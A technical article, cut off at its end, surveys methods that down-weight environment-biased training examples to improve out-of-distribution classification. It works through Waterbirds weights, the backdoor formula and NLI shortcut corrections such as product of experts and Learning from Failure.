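# Down-weighting environment-biased examples for out-of-distribution classification: methods and limits

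## The problem, and the weights one would use if the environment were known

Out-of-distribution classification means labelling examples that arise under different conditions from those in the training data. A classifier will use any regularity in its training set that helps predict the label, whether it belongs to the thing itself or to the circumstances in which people collected the data. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) describes a typical case. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water behind the animal, while tortoises appear against many backgrounds. A classifier can separate the two fairly well by background colour, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. That classifier is likely to fail on a sea turtle that has come ashore.

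One family of remedies changes the training data rather than the classifier. These methods estimate how well the environment alone predicts each training example's label, then down-weight or delete the examples where it predicts the label well. The weighted data should resemble data from an experiment that assigned environments at random. Most of these methods must infer the environment, so the weights they try to approximate are easiest to see in a dataset where it is known.

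### Waterbirds

That dataset is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto new landscapes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, have the label "waterbird", and all other species have the label "landbird". The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. This gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, as Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists them. (Anyone copying the counts from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*,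 should know that their table has the names of the birds and of the backgrounds the wrong way round.)

An environment is the conditions under which a set of examples was collected, and the relation between some features and the label can differ between environments. In the Waterbirds training environment, the background nearly determines which bird is in the picture, while in the test environment it carries no information about the bird. The background is a spurious attribute, a property of the input whose relation to the label changes between environments. It is also called the context, the bias attribute, the nuisance or the confounder. The bird's shape and plumage are stable features, because their relation to the label stays the same. All images with the same label and spurious attribute form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images the background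 predicts the label correctly, and these are the bias-aligned examples. The other 240, in which the background predicts the wrong bird, are the bias-conflicting examples.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, a number measuring how wrong each prediction is, with every example weighted equally. A rule that looks only at the background already gets 95% of the training images right, so ordinary training does little to favour a rule that looks at the bird. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, and reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%. Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, was 60.0%. The average is so high because they weighted the groups by their training proportions. In the test set itself, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, with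 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations. Kumar's ordinary classifier correctly labelled 99.7% of landbirds on land and 93.6% of waterbirds on water, but only 77.8% of landbirds on water and 57.3% of waterbirds on land.

The starting figure depends a good deal on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary training, after trying 50 random settings and keeping the one that did best on the worst group of a validation set with background labels. When they selected models without such labels, ordinary training lost 15.6 points on average over four datasets. A gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds therefore means little without knowing how the baseline was tuned.

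### From conditioning to intervening

Write *u* for the bird's own appearance, *b* for the background and *y* for the label. The probability of a label given a bird's appearance, in the data as they come, is

p(y | u) = Σ_b p(b | u) p(y | u, b)

The problem comes from the term p(b | u). Birds that look like ducks mostly appear with water, so any effect of water on the prediction is attributed to the bird's appearance. An intervention, written do(u) in causal inference, would set the bird's appearance and leave the backgrounds unchanged. Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with a cup of coffee. A thermometer reading of 70 degrees is good evidence that the coffee is hot, but forcing the thermometer to read 70 degrees does not heat the coffee.

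Conditioning and intervening come apart when there is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In Im and Cho's medical example, richer patients are more likely to get a medicine and also more likely to be healthy for other reasons, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients overstates what the medicine does. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, carry this scheme over to images. The class feature *u* takes the place of the treatment, the label that of the outcome and the spurious attribute that of the confounder. Intervening on *u* cuts its dependence on the background, so each background keeps its overall frequency whichever bird one puts in front of it:

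p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(b) p(y | u, b)

This is the backdoor formula, named after the indirect path from *u* to *y* through *b* that it blocks. It differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in using p(b) instead of p(b | u).

To compute this from observed data, multiply and divide each term by p(u | b). Since p(b) p(u | b) p(y | u, b) is just the joint probability p(y, u, b), the formula becomes

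p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(y, u, b) / p(u | b)

The numerator is the combination's frequency in the data. Dividing it by p(u | b) amounts to inverse probability weighting (IPW), which weights each example by one over the probability of its class feature given its spurious attribute. Statisticians call that probability the propensity score. In a randomised experiment, it is the same for every value of the spurious attribute. Im and Cho show that the conditional and interventional probabilities then coincide, so no correction is necessary.

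Do and colleagues weight each example's training loss by 1/p(u | b). They prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the quantity one would like to minimise, the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under intervention. The proof relies mainly on Jensen's inequality, by which the negative logarithm of an average over backgrounds is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms. The two are equal when the classifier gives a bird the same prediction on every background, which is the desired behaviour. Their weight also changes the class proportions. Keeping the training proportions requires an extra factor p(u) in the numerator, which also tightens the bound because p(u) is at most one. Weights with this numerator are called stabilised weights because they vary less.

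In practice nobody records *u*, so the label is used in its place and the weight becomes p(y)/p(y | b). This is a reasonable substitute where a class's appearance determines its label. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so the substitute is not exact even there.

### The weights for Waterbirds

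Landbirds make up 76.8% of the training images and waterbirds 23.2%. The shares are 98.4% and 1.6% among the 3,554 images with a land background, and 14.8% and 85.2% among the 1,241 with a water background. A landbird on land therefore gets a weight of 0.768/0.984, or about 0.78, and a waterbird on land gets 0.232/0.0158, or about 14.7.

| Group | Images | Share of images with that background | Weight p(y)/p(y given b) | Weighted count | Weights rescaled, largest = 1 | Weights rescaled, smallest = 1 |
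|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 98.4% | 0.78 | 2,729 | 0.053 | 2.86 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 14.8% | 5.18 | 953 | 0.352 | 19.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.6% | 14.7 | 825 | 1 | 54.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 85.2% | 0.27 | 288 | 0.018 | 1 |

After weighting, landbirds make up 2,729 of the 3,554 examples with land backgrounds and 953 of the 1,241 with water backgrounds, or 76.8% of each. Label and background are now independent, so a classifier gains nothing by using the background alone. The weighting leaves the totals for each bird type and each background unchanged. Label and background are also independent in the test set, which has nearly the same share of landbirds (77.8%), but half of the test images have land backgrounds, compared with 74% of the weighted training data.

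These weights depend on how much the background raises the chance of the label, so group size is a poor guide to them. Waterbirds on water get the lowest weight because water raises the chance of a waterbird from 23% to 85%. Landbirds on land are by far the largest group, but they get a higher weight because land raises the chance of a landbird only from 77% to 98%.

Balancing the data reduces precision. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is 4,795² divided by about 19,300, or roughly 1,190, about a quarter of the actual number of examples. The 56 waterbirds on land now carry 17% of the total weight and account for 63% of the sum of squared weights, so if those images share a peculiarity, the classifier may well learn it.

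Other weights achieve the same independence but leave a smaller effective sample size. The weight 1/p(y | b) gives each waterbird on land a weight of 63.5, makes the two labels equally common, and leaves an effective sample size of about 385. Weighting each example by one over the size of its group, which makes all four groups count equally, leaves about 650.

Some descriptions of these methods say that they down-weight the aligned examples, and others say that they up-weight the conflicting ones. The last two columns of the table show that these descriptions differ only in scale. Dividing all the weights by the largest leaves every weight at or below one, which looks like pure down-weighting, and dividing by the smallest leaves every weight at or above one, which looks like pure up-weighting. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, so any common factor cancels. Without that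 division, the factor multiplies every gradient, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

### Training with known groups

Weights can be applied by multiplying each example's loss or by sampling each example with probability proportional to its weight. The two are equivalent in expectation, as Hill and colleagues note for class weights. Do and colleagues found that weighting the loss often worked better, which they attribute to diversity, since sampling repeats the same few rare images and leaves out many of the common ones. However, large loss weights make training unstable, and the many aligned examples contribute only minute updates. Do and colleagues therefore rescaled the largest weight to 10 and moved gradually from equal weights to the final ones during training. They had no labels for the spurious attribute, so they estimated the weights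 with a bias model, an auxiliary classifier meant to rely on that attribute. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the digit, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6% when 0.5% of the training examples were bias-conflicting.

With true group labels, the gain on Waterbirds is large. Kumar sampled the four groups equally and raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 85.8% in a single run. Accuracy fell slightly on the two common groups, from 99.7% to 96.8% for landbirds on land and from 93.6% to 91.9% for waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues also sampled the groups equally and raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%. The same method did not help on their language task, MultiNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for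 ordinary training, apparently because the rare group received too much emphasis.

Sagawa and colleagues' own method, Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), also needs to know the groups, but it does not fix their weights in advance. It looks for the classifier whose largest group loss is smallest:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ) in group g]

where θ stands for the network's parameters. During training the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and scales the network's updates by it. The result was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. For convex losses Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights would lead to the same solution. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, there may be none. Their counterexample has two data points and one parameter: the best solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6,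 and every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, equal sampling of the groups reached 87.6% on Waterbirds and Group DRO 87.1%, a difference well within the spread between runs, but Group DRO led by more than eight points on MultiNLI. Both methods also need regularization, such as early stopping, because the weights can become irrelevant once a network fits every training example.

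### What the formula assumes

The derivation rests on conditions that the data cannot fully confirm. Wu, Inouye and Xie (2025) list the standard ones in *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals*. Consistency requires that the observed outcome is the one for the treatment received. Unconfoundedness requires that no common cause remains after accounting for the recorded attributes. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that every treatment occurs with every value of those attributes. For images, Do and colleagues add that both the class feature and the spurious attribute must be recoverable from the input.

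Suppose most of the waterbird photographs had also come from one camera with a bluish tint. Weights based on the background would leave the link between tint and label largely intact, so the classifier could rely on the tint instead. One could weight on both attributes together, but Im and Cho warn that each added attribute makes overlap harder to satisfy. Splitting the 56 waterbirds on land by tint would leave some combinations with very few images, or none.

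Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO with a badly specified attribute on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender. They withheld gender and supplied lipstick and four irrelevant traits, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender and 37.8% for ordinary training, so supplying a related attribute recovered most of the benefit.

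Lack of overlap is a matter of degree. If Waterbirds had five waterbirds on land instead of 56, each would need a weight of about 157, and the effective sample size would drop to about 170. With none, p(waterbird | land) would be zero and no finite weights could balance the data. Smoothing the probability estimate would not help, because there would be no image to weight. Do and colleagues cap their weights for this reason. The cap limits the influence of a few rare images, but it leaves part of the original correlation in place wherever it applies.

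Recoverability matters because the image is the classifier's only input. The backdoor formula averages p(y | u, b) over backgrounds, and a network can represent that probability only if the pixels reveal both *u* and *b*, as they clearly do on Waterbirds. An attribute that the image doesn't reveal could still be used in the weights if someone had recorded it, but no bias model could estimate it from the images.

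### In what sense the result is causal

Do and colleagues treat the bird's appearance as a cause of the label. This fits the view of Liu and colleagues that the pixels cause human annotators to choose a label. In many image tasks, it is more natural to treat the label as a cause of the image. Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, give the example of pneumonia, which produces signs in a chest X-ray. The hospital is a confounder there because it is related both to how common the disease is among its patients and to how its machines render the image. The quantity of interest is now p(x | do(y)), the distribution of images one would see after assigning the disease without regard to hospital.

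Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, show how to draw data from that distribution. For each desired label, their procedure samples images with that label, with probabilities proportional to 1/p(y | b). Any classifier can then train on the resampled set without modification. The weights are the same as before, although the assumed causal direction is reversed. In a test with handwritten 2s and 6s whose brightness was correlated with the digit, a random forest trained on the original data scored 96% on similar data and 58% on data where brightness and digit were unrelated. Guessing would give 50%. When trained on the resampled data, the random forest scored 97% and 93%, respectively.

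Little and Badawy also treat the case where the confounder is unmeasured but a mediator is available, a variable through which the label exerts all its influence on the image. They computed different weights from the mediator, which raised accuracy on unconfounded digits from 52% to 86%. Gowda and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks and found that simple rebalancing did well when the confounder was known, while causal bootstrapping had its advantage when the confounder was unknown.

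Whatever the causal graph, the stabilised weights turn the training distribution into

q(x, y, b) = p(y) p(b) p(x | y, b)

in which label and setting are independent. Whether the images of a given label in this distribution also show a causal effect of that label is a further question, and the answer depends on the graph. The backdoor criterion, as Little and Badawy state it, excludes any variable that is itself an effect of *y*. Waterbirds fails this condition on a strict reading. Sagawa and colleagues chose each background after the bird and according to its label, so in the process that made the dataset the label causes the background. Assigning a label in that process would bring the matching background along with it, and p(x | do(y)) would simply equal p(x | y), correlation included. Little and Badawy's digits invite the same objection, since they draw brightness as a common cause while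 describing a simulation that sets brightness from the digit.

The weights still help on Waterbirds because label and background are independent in the test set, and because a waterbird on land looks much the same in the training and test sets, so p(x | y, b) stays roughly the same. "Approximating a causal effect" is therefore best read as imitating data from a randomised experiment. It is literally true only if someone has stated a causal graph and can defend it.

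Little and Badawy's study of Parkinson's disease pooled voice recordings from three laboratories in different countries. The laboratories differed in recording conditions and number of recordings, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by recognising the laboratory. Resampling raised accuracy on unconfounded recordings from 57% to 69%. It lowered accuracy on recordings with the original confounding from 90% to 73%, which suggests how much of the 90% came from telling the laboratories apart.

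## A bias named in advance: natural language inference

The Parkinson's recordings came with the name of the laboratory that made them. Text datasets rarely include such a record, but once someone has noticed a shortcut in a dataset, a short program can usually check every example for it. Researchers can then train a bias model whose only input is the shortcut. Much of the early work of this kind dealt with natural language inference.

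### The task and its two shortcuts

Each example in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The MultiNLI dataset has 392,702 training pairs. Crowd workers were given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind. Negating the premise is a quick way to write a contradiction, so words like "not" and "never" became clues to that label.

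A model can therefore predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 52.5% of pairs in MultiNLI and 61.8% in SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy.

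The other shortcut is word overlap, which is unrelated to the overlap condition for weighting. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs in the MultiNLI training set that are entailments and 261 that are not. To test whether classifiers rely on this shortcut, they built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

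A classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All were nearly perfect on the entailed half and mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed half. BERT misclassified every pair in which the only change was a swap of subject and object.

### One minus the bias model's probability

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a linear bias model on five word-overlap features. These record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur there, what percentage of them do, and (in two versions) how far the words of one sentence are in meaning from the nearest words of the other. In training this model, Clark and colleagues gave entailed and non-entailed pairs equal total weight, and they made it split the non-entailment probability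 evenly between neutral and contradiction. If b_y is the probability that the bias model gives to an example's true label, the example's weight in training the main classifier is

w = 1 − b_y

Suppose the bias model had only one feature, whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Entailments make up a third of MultiNLI, so giving entailed and non-entailed pairs equal total weight means counting each entailed pair twice. With McCoy and colleagues' counts, the bias model would give a full-overlap pair an entailment probability of 2 × 2,158 / (2 × 2,158 + 261), or 0.943, and neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.0285 each. An entailed pair, such as the one about the judge whom the actor paid, gets a weight of 0.057. A pair with the roles reversed gets 0.971, about 17 times as much. The 2,158 entailed pairs then have a total weight of 123, and the 261 others have a total of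 254. Entailment's share of the full-overlap pairs drops from 89% to 33%, compared with 25% among all other pairs, so word overlap becomes only a weak clue to the label.

The inverse probability weight p(y)/p(y | b) would give nearly the same ratio between the two kinds of pair, 16.5 instead of 17. But it would leave the total weight of the full-overlap pairs at 2,419, whereas Clark and colleagues' weight, 1 − b_y, cuts it to 377. Their weight therefore balances the labels and also removes most of the influence of the examples where the shortcut is strong.

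The weight 1 − b_y and the inverse probability weight can differ much more when there are three labels. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues prefixed each hypothesis with a number that matched the label only 3% of the time, so the number nearly ruled out one label. A bias model then gives each of the other two labels a probability of about 0.485. Under 1 − b_y, the rare matching examples get a weight of 0.97 and the rest get 0.515, a ratio of less than two. Inverse probability weights would have a ratio of 16. Weighting by 1 − b_y reached 70.4% on test data with random numbers, not much better than the 68.1% from ordinary training. A classifier trained with random numbers reached 78.9%.

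### Adding log-probabilities instead

Clark and colleagues' main proposal was a different use of the same bias model, the product of experts, which He and colleagues developed at the same time. Every example keeps a weight of one. During training, the main classifier's probabilities p are combined with the bias model's probabilities b:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The loss depends on the combined prediction p̂, but training updates only the main classifier, which is used alone at test time. If the main classifier starts by giving each label a probability of one third, the combined probability of the true label for the entailed pair above is already 0.943. The gradient on the true label's score then has magnitude 1 − 0.943 = 0.057, compared with 0.667 in ordinary training. For the reversed pair, the magnitude is 0.971. He and colleagues show that an example contributes no gradient if the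 bias model is certain and right, and the ordinary gradient if the bias model gives every label the same probability. When the bias model is confidently wrong, the main classifier has to outweigh it, so it continues to learn from examples it would already get right alone.

In the experiment with the nearly excluded label, the product reached 77.3%. Its derivation assumes that, given the label, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed when the first was reliable. The main classifier learned to cancel the bias model's expected mistakes, and accuracy was 71.9%, about seven points below training without the bias. The learned-mixin variant, which learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example, reached 75.8%.

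Clark and colleagues trained BERT on the real data eight times with each method. The last two columns give their results averaged over the three types of pair in HANS.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Weighting by 1 − b_y | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
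| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |

Weighting was only meant as a baseline, but it did best on HANS. Its seven-point gain combines a 34-point rise on the non-entailed half with a fall of about 21 points on the entailed half. A classifier that had merely become more likely to answer "not entailed" whenever the words overlap would show part of this pattern. Weighting did little on Clark and colleagues' other tasks. On questions about images whose typical answers change between training and test, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.1%, while learned-mixin reached 48.7%.

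### The loss on ordinary test data

Both weighting and the product of experts lose about a point on MultiNLI itself. Some loss is expected because word overlap does predict the label there, and the methods also reduce the effective amount of training data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that the product's loss came largely from pairs that the bias model classifies correctly, since these give the main classifier little training signal. Putting the bias model back at test time restored the MultiNLI accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS. The drop was larger when He and colleagues deleted every example that the bias model got right.

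Utama and colleagues' answer, confidence regularisation, keeps these examples in training but lowers how confident the classifier should be about them. First they train a teacher, a copy of the main classifier, in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities p for each example according to β, the probability that the bias model gives to the true label:

target_j = p_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p_k^(1−β)

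Finally, they train a new classifier to reproduce these targets. Suppose the teacher gives the true label 96% and the other two 2% each. For the entailed pair, with β = 0.943, the target for entailment falls to 38% and the other two labels get 31% each. For the reversed pair, with β = 0.0285, the target for the true label stays at about 96%. The new classifier still learns from the entailed pair that entailment is the most likely answer, but it is no longer rewarded for being certain because of word overlap.

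HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without the bias model, gave 64.4% on HANS, so the bias model accounts for only part of the gain.

Confidence regularisation did less well where the shortcut was more widespread. In a dataset of Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. The bias model gave the true label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI, so most training targets were close to uniform. On test pairs that share most of their words but are not duplicates, confidence regularisation raised accuracy only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on true duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%.

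### A weak model in place of a named shortcut

A bias model can also pick up shortcuts that nobody has named, if it is too weak to learn the task properly. In a second paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of BERT on just 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three rounds and used its probabilities on the remaining examples. This model picked up several shortcuts at once, so more examples lost weight. To compensate, they gradually flattened its probabilities during training, so that the down-weighted examples regained some influence. *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that weighting with this bias model gave 69.7% on HANS and 82.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 69.2% and 83.5% for the word-overlap model.

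*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used all the training data but a much smaller network, TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. In a sample of 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong, 43% were hypotheses containing a negation that it had labelled contradiction, and another 43% were pairs with high word overlap that it had labelled entailment, so it had learned both known shortcuts without either being specified. With TinyBERT as the bias model, the product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

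The bias model must stay weak, however. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main classifier got 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. If the bias model learns much of the task itself, the main classifier has little left to learn except the bias model's mistakes. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) avoids a separate network by deriving the bias model from the main classifier's shallow representations and training the two together.

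### Naming shortcuts automatically

More recent work returns to explicit shortcuts but uses language models to find them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short expression that is true or false of any example. They kept the patterns whose association with a label held in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, they had a language model remove it from an example without changing the correct answer. They counted the pattern as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label then fell.

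Ten patterns from MultiNLI passed the statistical tests, including word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio with its label was about ten. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not by itself show that a classifier depends on it.

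With these patterns as the bias model's features, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Adding inverse probability weights raised it to 65.0%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The total gain is larger than Clark and colleagues', but the baseline is ten points lower and the final accuracy is also lower. RoBERTa reached 74.5% with ordinary training, which is higher than BERT with any of the corrections above. Using the product of experts and the weights together raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 78.6%.

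On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are correlated with toxicity, the extra weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 64.7% for BERT and from 64.9% to 61.8% for RoBERTa. Retraining only BERT's last layer, on data balanced with the discovered patterns, gave 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, Jaimes (2025) changes the text instead of the weights, by looking for two-word phrases that give away the label and generating edited premises that reverse that label.

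### What the weights leave uncorrected

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be written as a true-or-false expression, which excludes topic and style. Any method that starts from named shortcuts has a similar limit, and correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. MultiNLI has 261 full-overlap pairs that are not entailments, and McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". Weights based on word overlap make these pairs far more influential. A classifier could fit them by learning that a negation in only the premise means contradiction, which would not help it work out who paid whom.

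Utama and colleagues looked for such side effects by testing their MultiNLI classifiers on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation against word overlap alone raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and lowered it by 0.5 and 0.6 points on the other two. With the weak BERT as the bias model, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that correcting several shortcuts at once works better than correcting only one.

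Even a shortcut named in advance remains in the network after down-weighting. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a linear classifier to tell from BERT's internal representation whether all the hypothesis words occurred in the premise. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time when BERT had ordinary training on MultiNLI, and 93.6% when BERT was trained with weights of the form (1 − b_y)^γ, which reduce to Clark and colleagues' weights when γ is one. Yet the same weights had raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS from 38.9% to 75.3%. Larger values of γ, which down-weight the biased examples more strongly, made the shortcut even easier to detect. On SNLI, two of the seven corrected models were exceptions to the trend. This isn't necessarily a defect, because a network may well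 need to recognise word overlap to handle such pairs correctly. But it suggests that retraining the last layer on ordinary data could bring the shortcut back.

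## Learning from Failure: weights from a deliberately biased network

TinyBERT was useful as a bias model because it was small. *Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a bias model as large as the main classifier and changes its loss so that it keeps relying on whatever it learned first. LfF doesn't require the spurious attribute to be labeled or described, but it assumes that the attribute is easier to learn than the task. This assumption rests on two observations about how networks train.

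### Harmful and harmless bias

Nam and colleagues used images with two properties, either of which can serve as the label. For the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, they assigned each digit its own randomly drawn colour. A bias-aligned image shows a digit in its assigned colour, with slight random variation, and a bias-conflicting image shows it in one of the other nine. The training set has 60,000 images. Corrupted CIFAR-10 follows the same plan with 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind is assigned its own corruption, such as fog, frost or pixelation, and the dataset's two versions use different sets of ten corruptions. The unbiased test sets contain every pairing equally often, so a classifier that used only the colour would score 10%.

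With the digit as the label and colour aligned with it in 99% of the training images, ordinary training reached 50.34% accuracy on the unbiased test, compared with 96.41% for the same network trained on unbiased data. Nam and colleagues then made colour the label and the digit the spurious attribute. Accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% after unbiased training. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, bias in the training data lowered accuracy on objects from 80.00% to 22.72%, but it lowered accuracy on corruptions only from 99.62% to 98.34%. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. They call such a bias malignant, and a harmless one benign.

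The second observation is that when the bias is harmful, the loss on aligned examples quickly falls to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rises and starts to fall only once the network has fitted the aligned ones. When the bias is harmless, the two losses are almost indistinguishable. The loss can therefore separate aligned from conflicting examples early in training, without anyone having named the attribute.

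"Easier" has no independent definition here, since one finds out which attribute is easier by watching which one the network learns. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for a simplified model with two classes:

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the stable feature, and α is the share of aligned examples. They prove that, when the condition holds, for some time after training starts the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, on every aligned example and above it on every conflicting one. The spurious feature has to be only about 1% stronger than the stable one when 99.5% of examples are aligned, but 67% stronger when 80% are. The proof covers networks that behave almost like linear models during training, so it supports the observation but doesn't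 establish it for networks in general.

### Amplifying early successes

LfF trains the bias model and the main classifier side by side, updating both on every batch. The bias model minimises the generalised cross-entropy

GCE(p, y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q

where p_y is the probability it gives to the true label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy (CE), −log p_y. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p_y. The effect of q is clearest in the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ:

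∂GCE/∂θ = p_y^q · ∂CE/∂θ

Each example's ordinary gradient is multiplied by p_y^q, so examples that the network already gets right count for more than those it gets wrong.

Suppose that 99.5% of the images are aligned, or 199 for each conflicting one, and that the bias model has already learned the colours. It gives the true digit a probability of 0.999 on aligned images and 0.01 on conflicting ones. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the true label's score has magnitude 1 − p_y. This is 0.99 for the conflicting image, about five times the total of 0.2 for the 199 aligned ones, so the conflicting image pushes the network towards learning the digit's shape. With generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, the conflicting image's gradient shrinks to 0.04 while the aligned images' total stays at about 0.2, so the balance favours colour by about five to one.

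Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed this loss for a different problem, training a network to ignore mislabelled examples. Ordinary cross-entropy emphasises these examples because the network keeps getting them wrong. Setting q to 1 protects best against wrong labels in theory, but it makes training very slow. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy with q = 1 peaked at 38.29% over 2,000 passes through the data, whereas ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Nam and colleagues used Zhang and Sabuncu's value of q = 0.7 and in effect treated conflicting examples as label errors.

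The amplification was essential. On Colored MNIST, the bias model classified aligned images perfectly and did little better than guessing on conflicting ones. When Nam and colleagues trained the bias model with ordinary cross-entropy instead, it also learned part of the digit task. The main classifier's accuracy when 99% of the images were aligned then fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than with ordinary training.

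### The relative difficulty score

The main classifier minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty score:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

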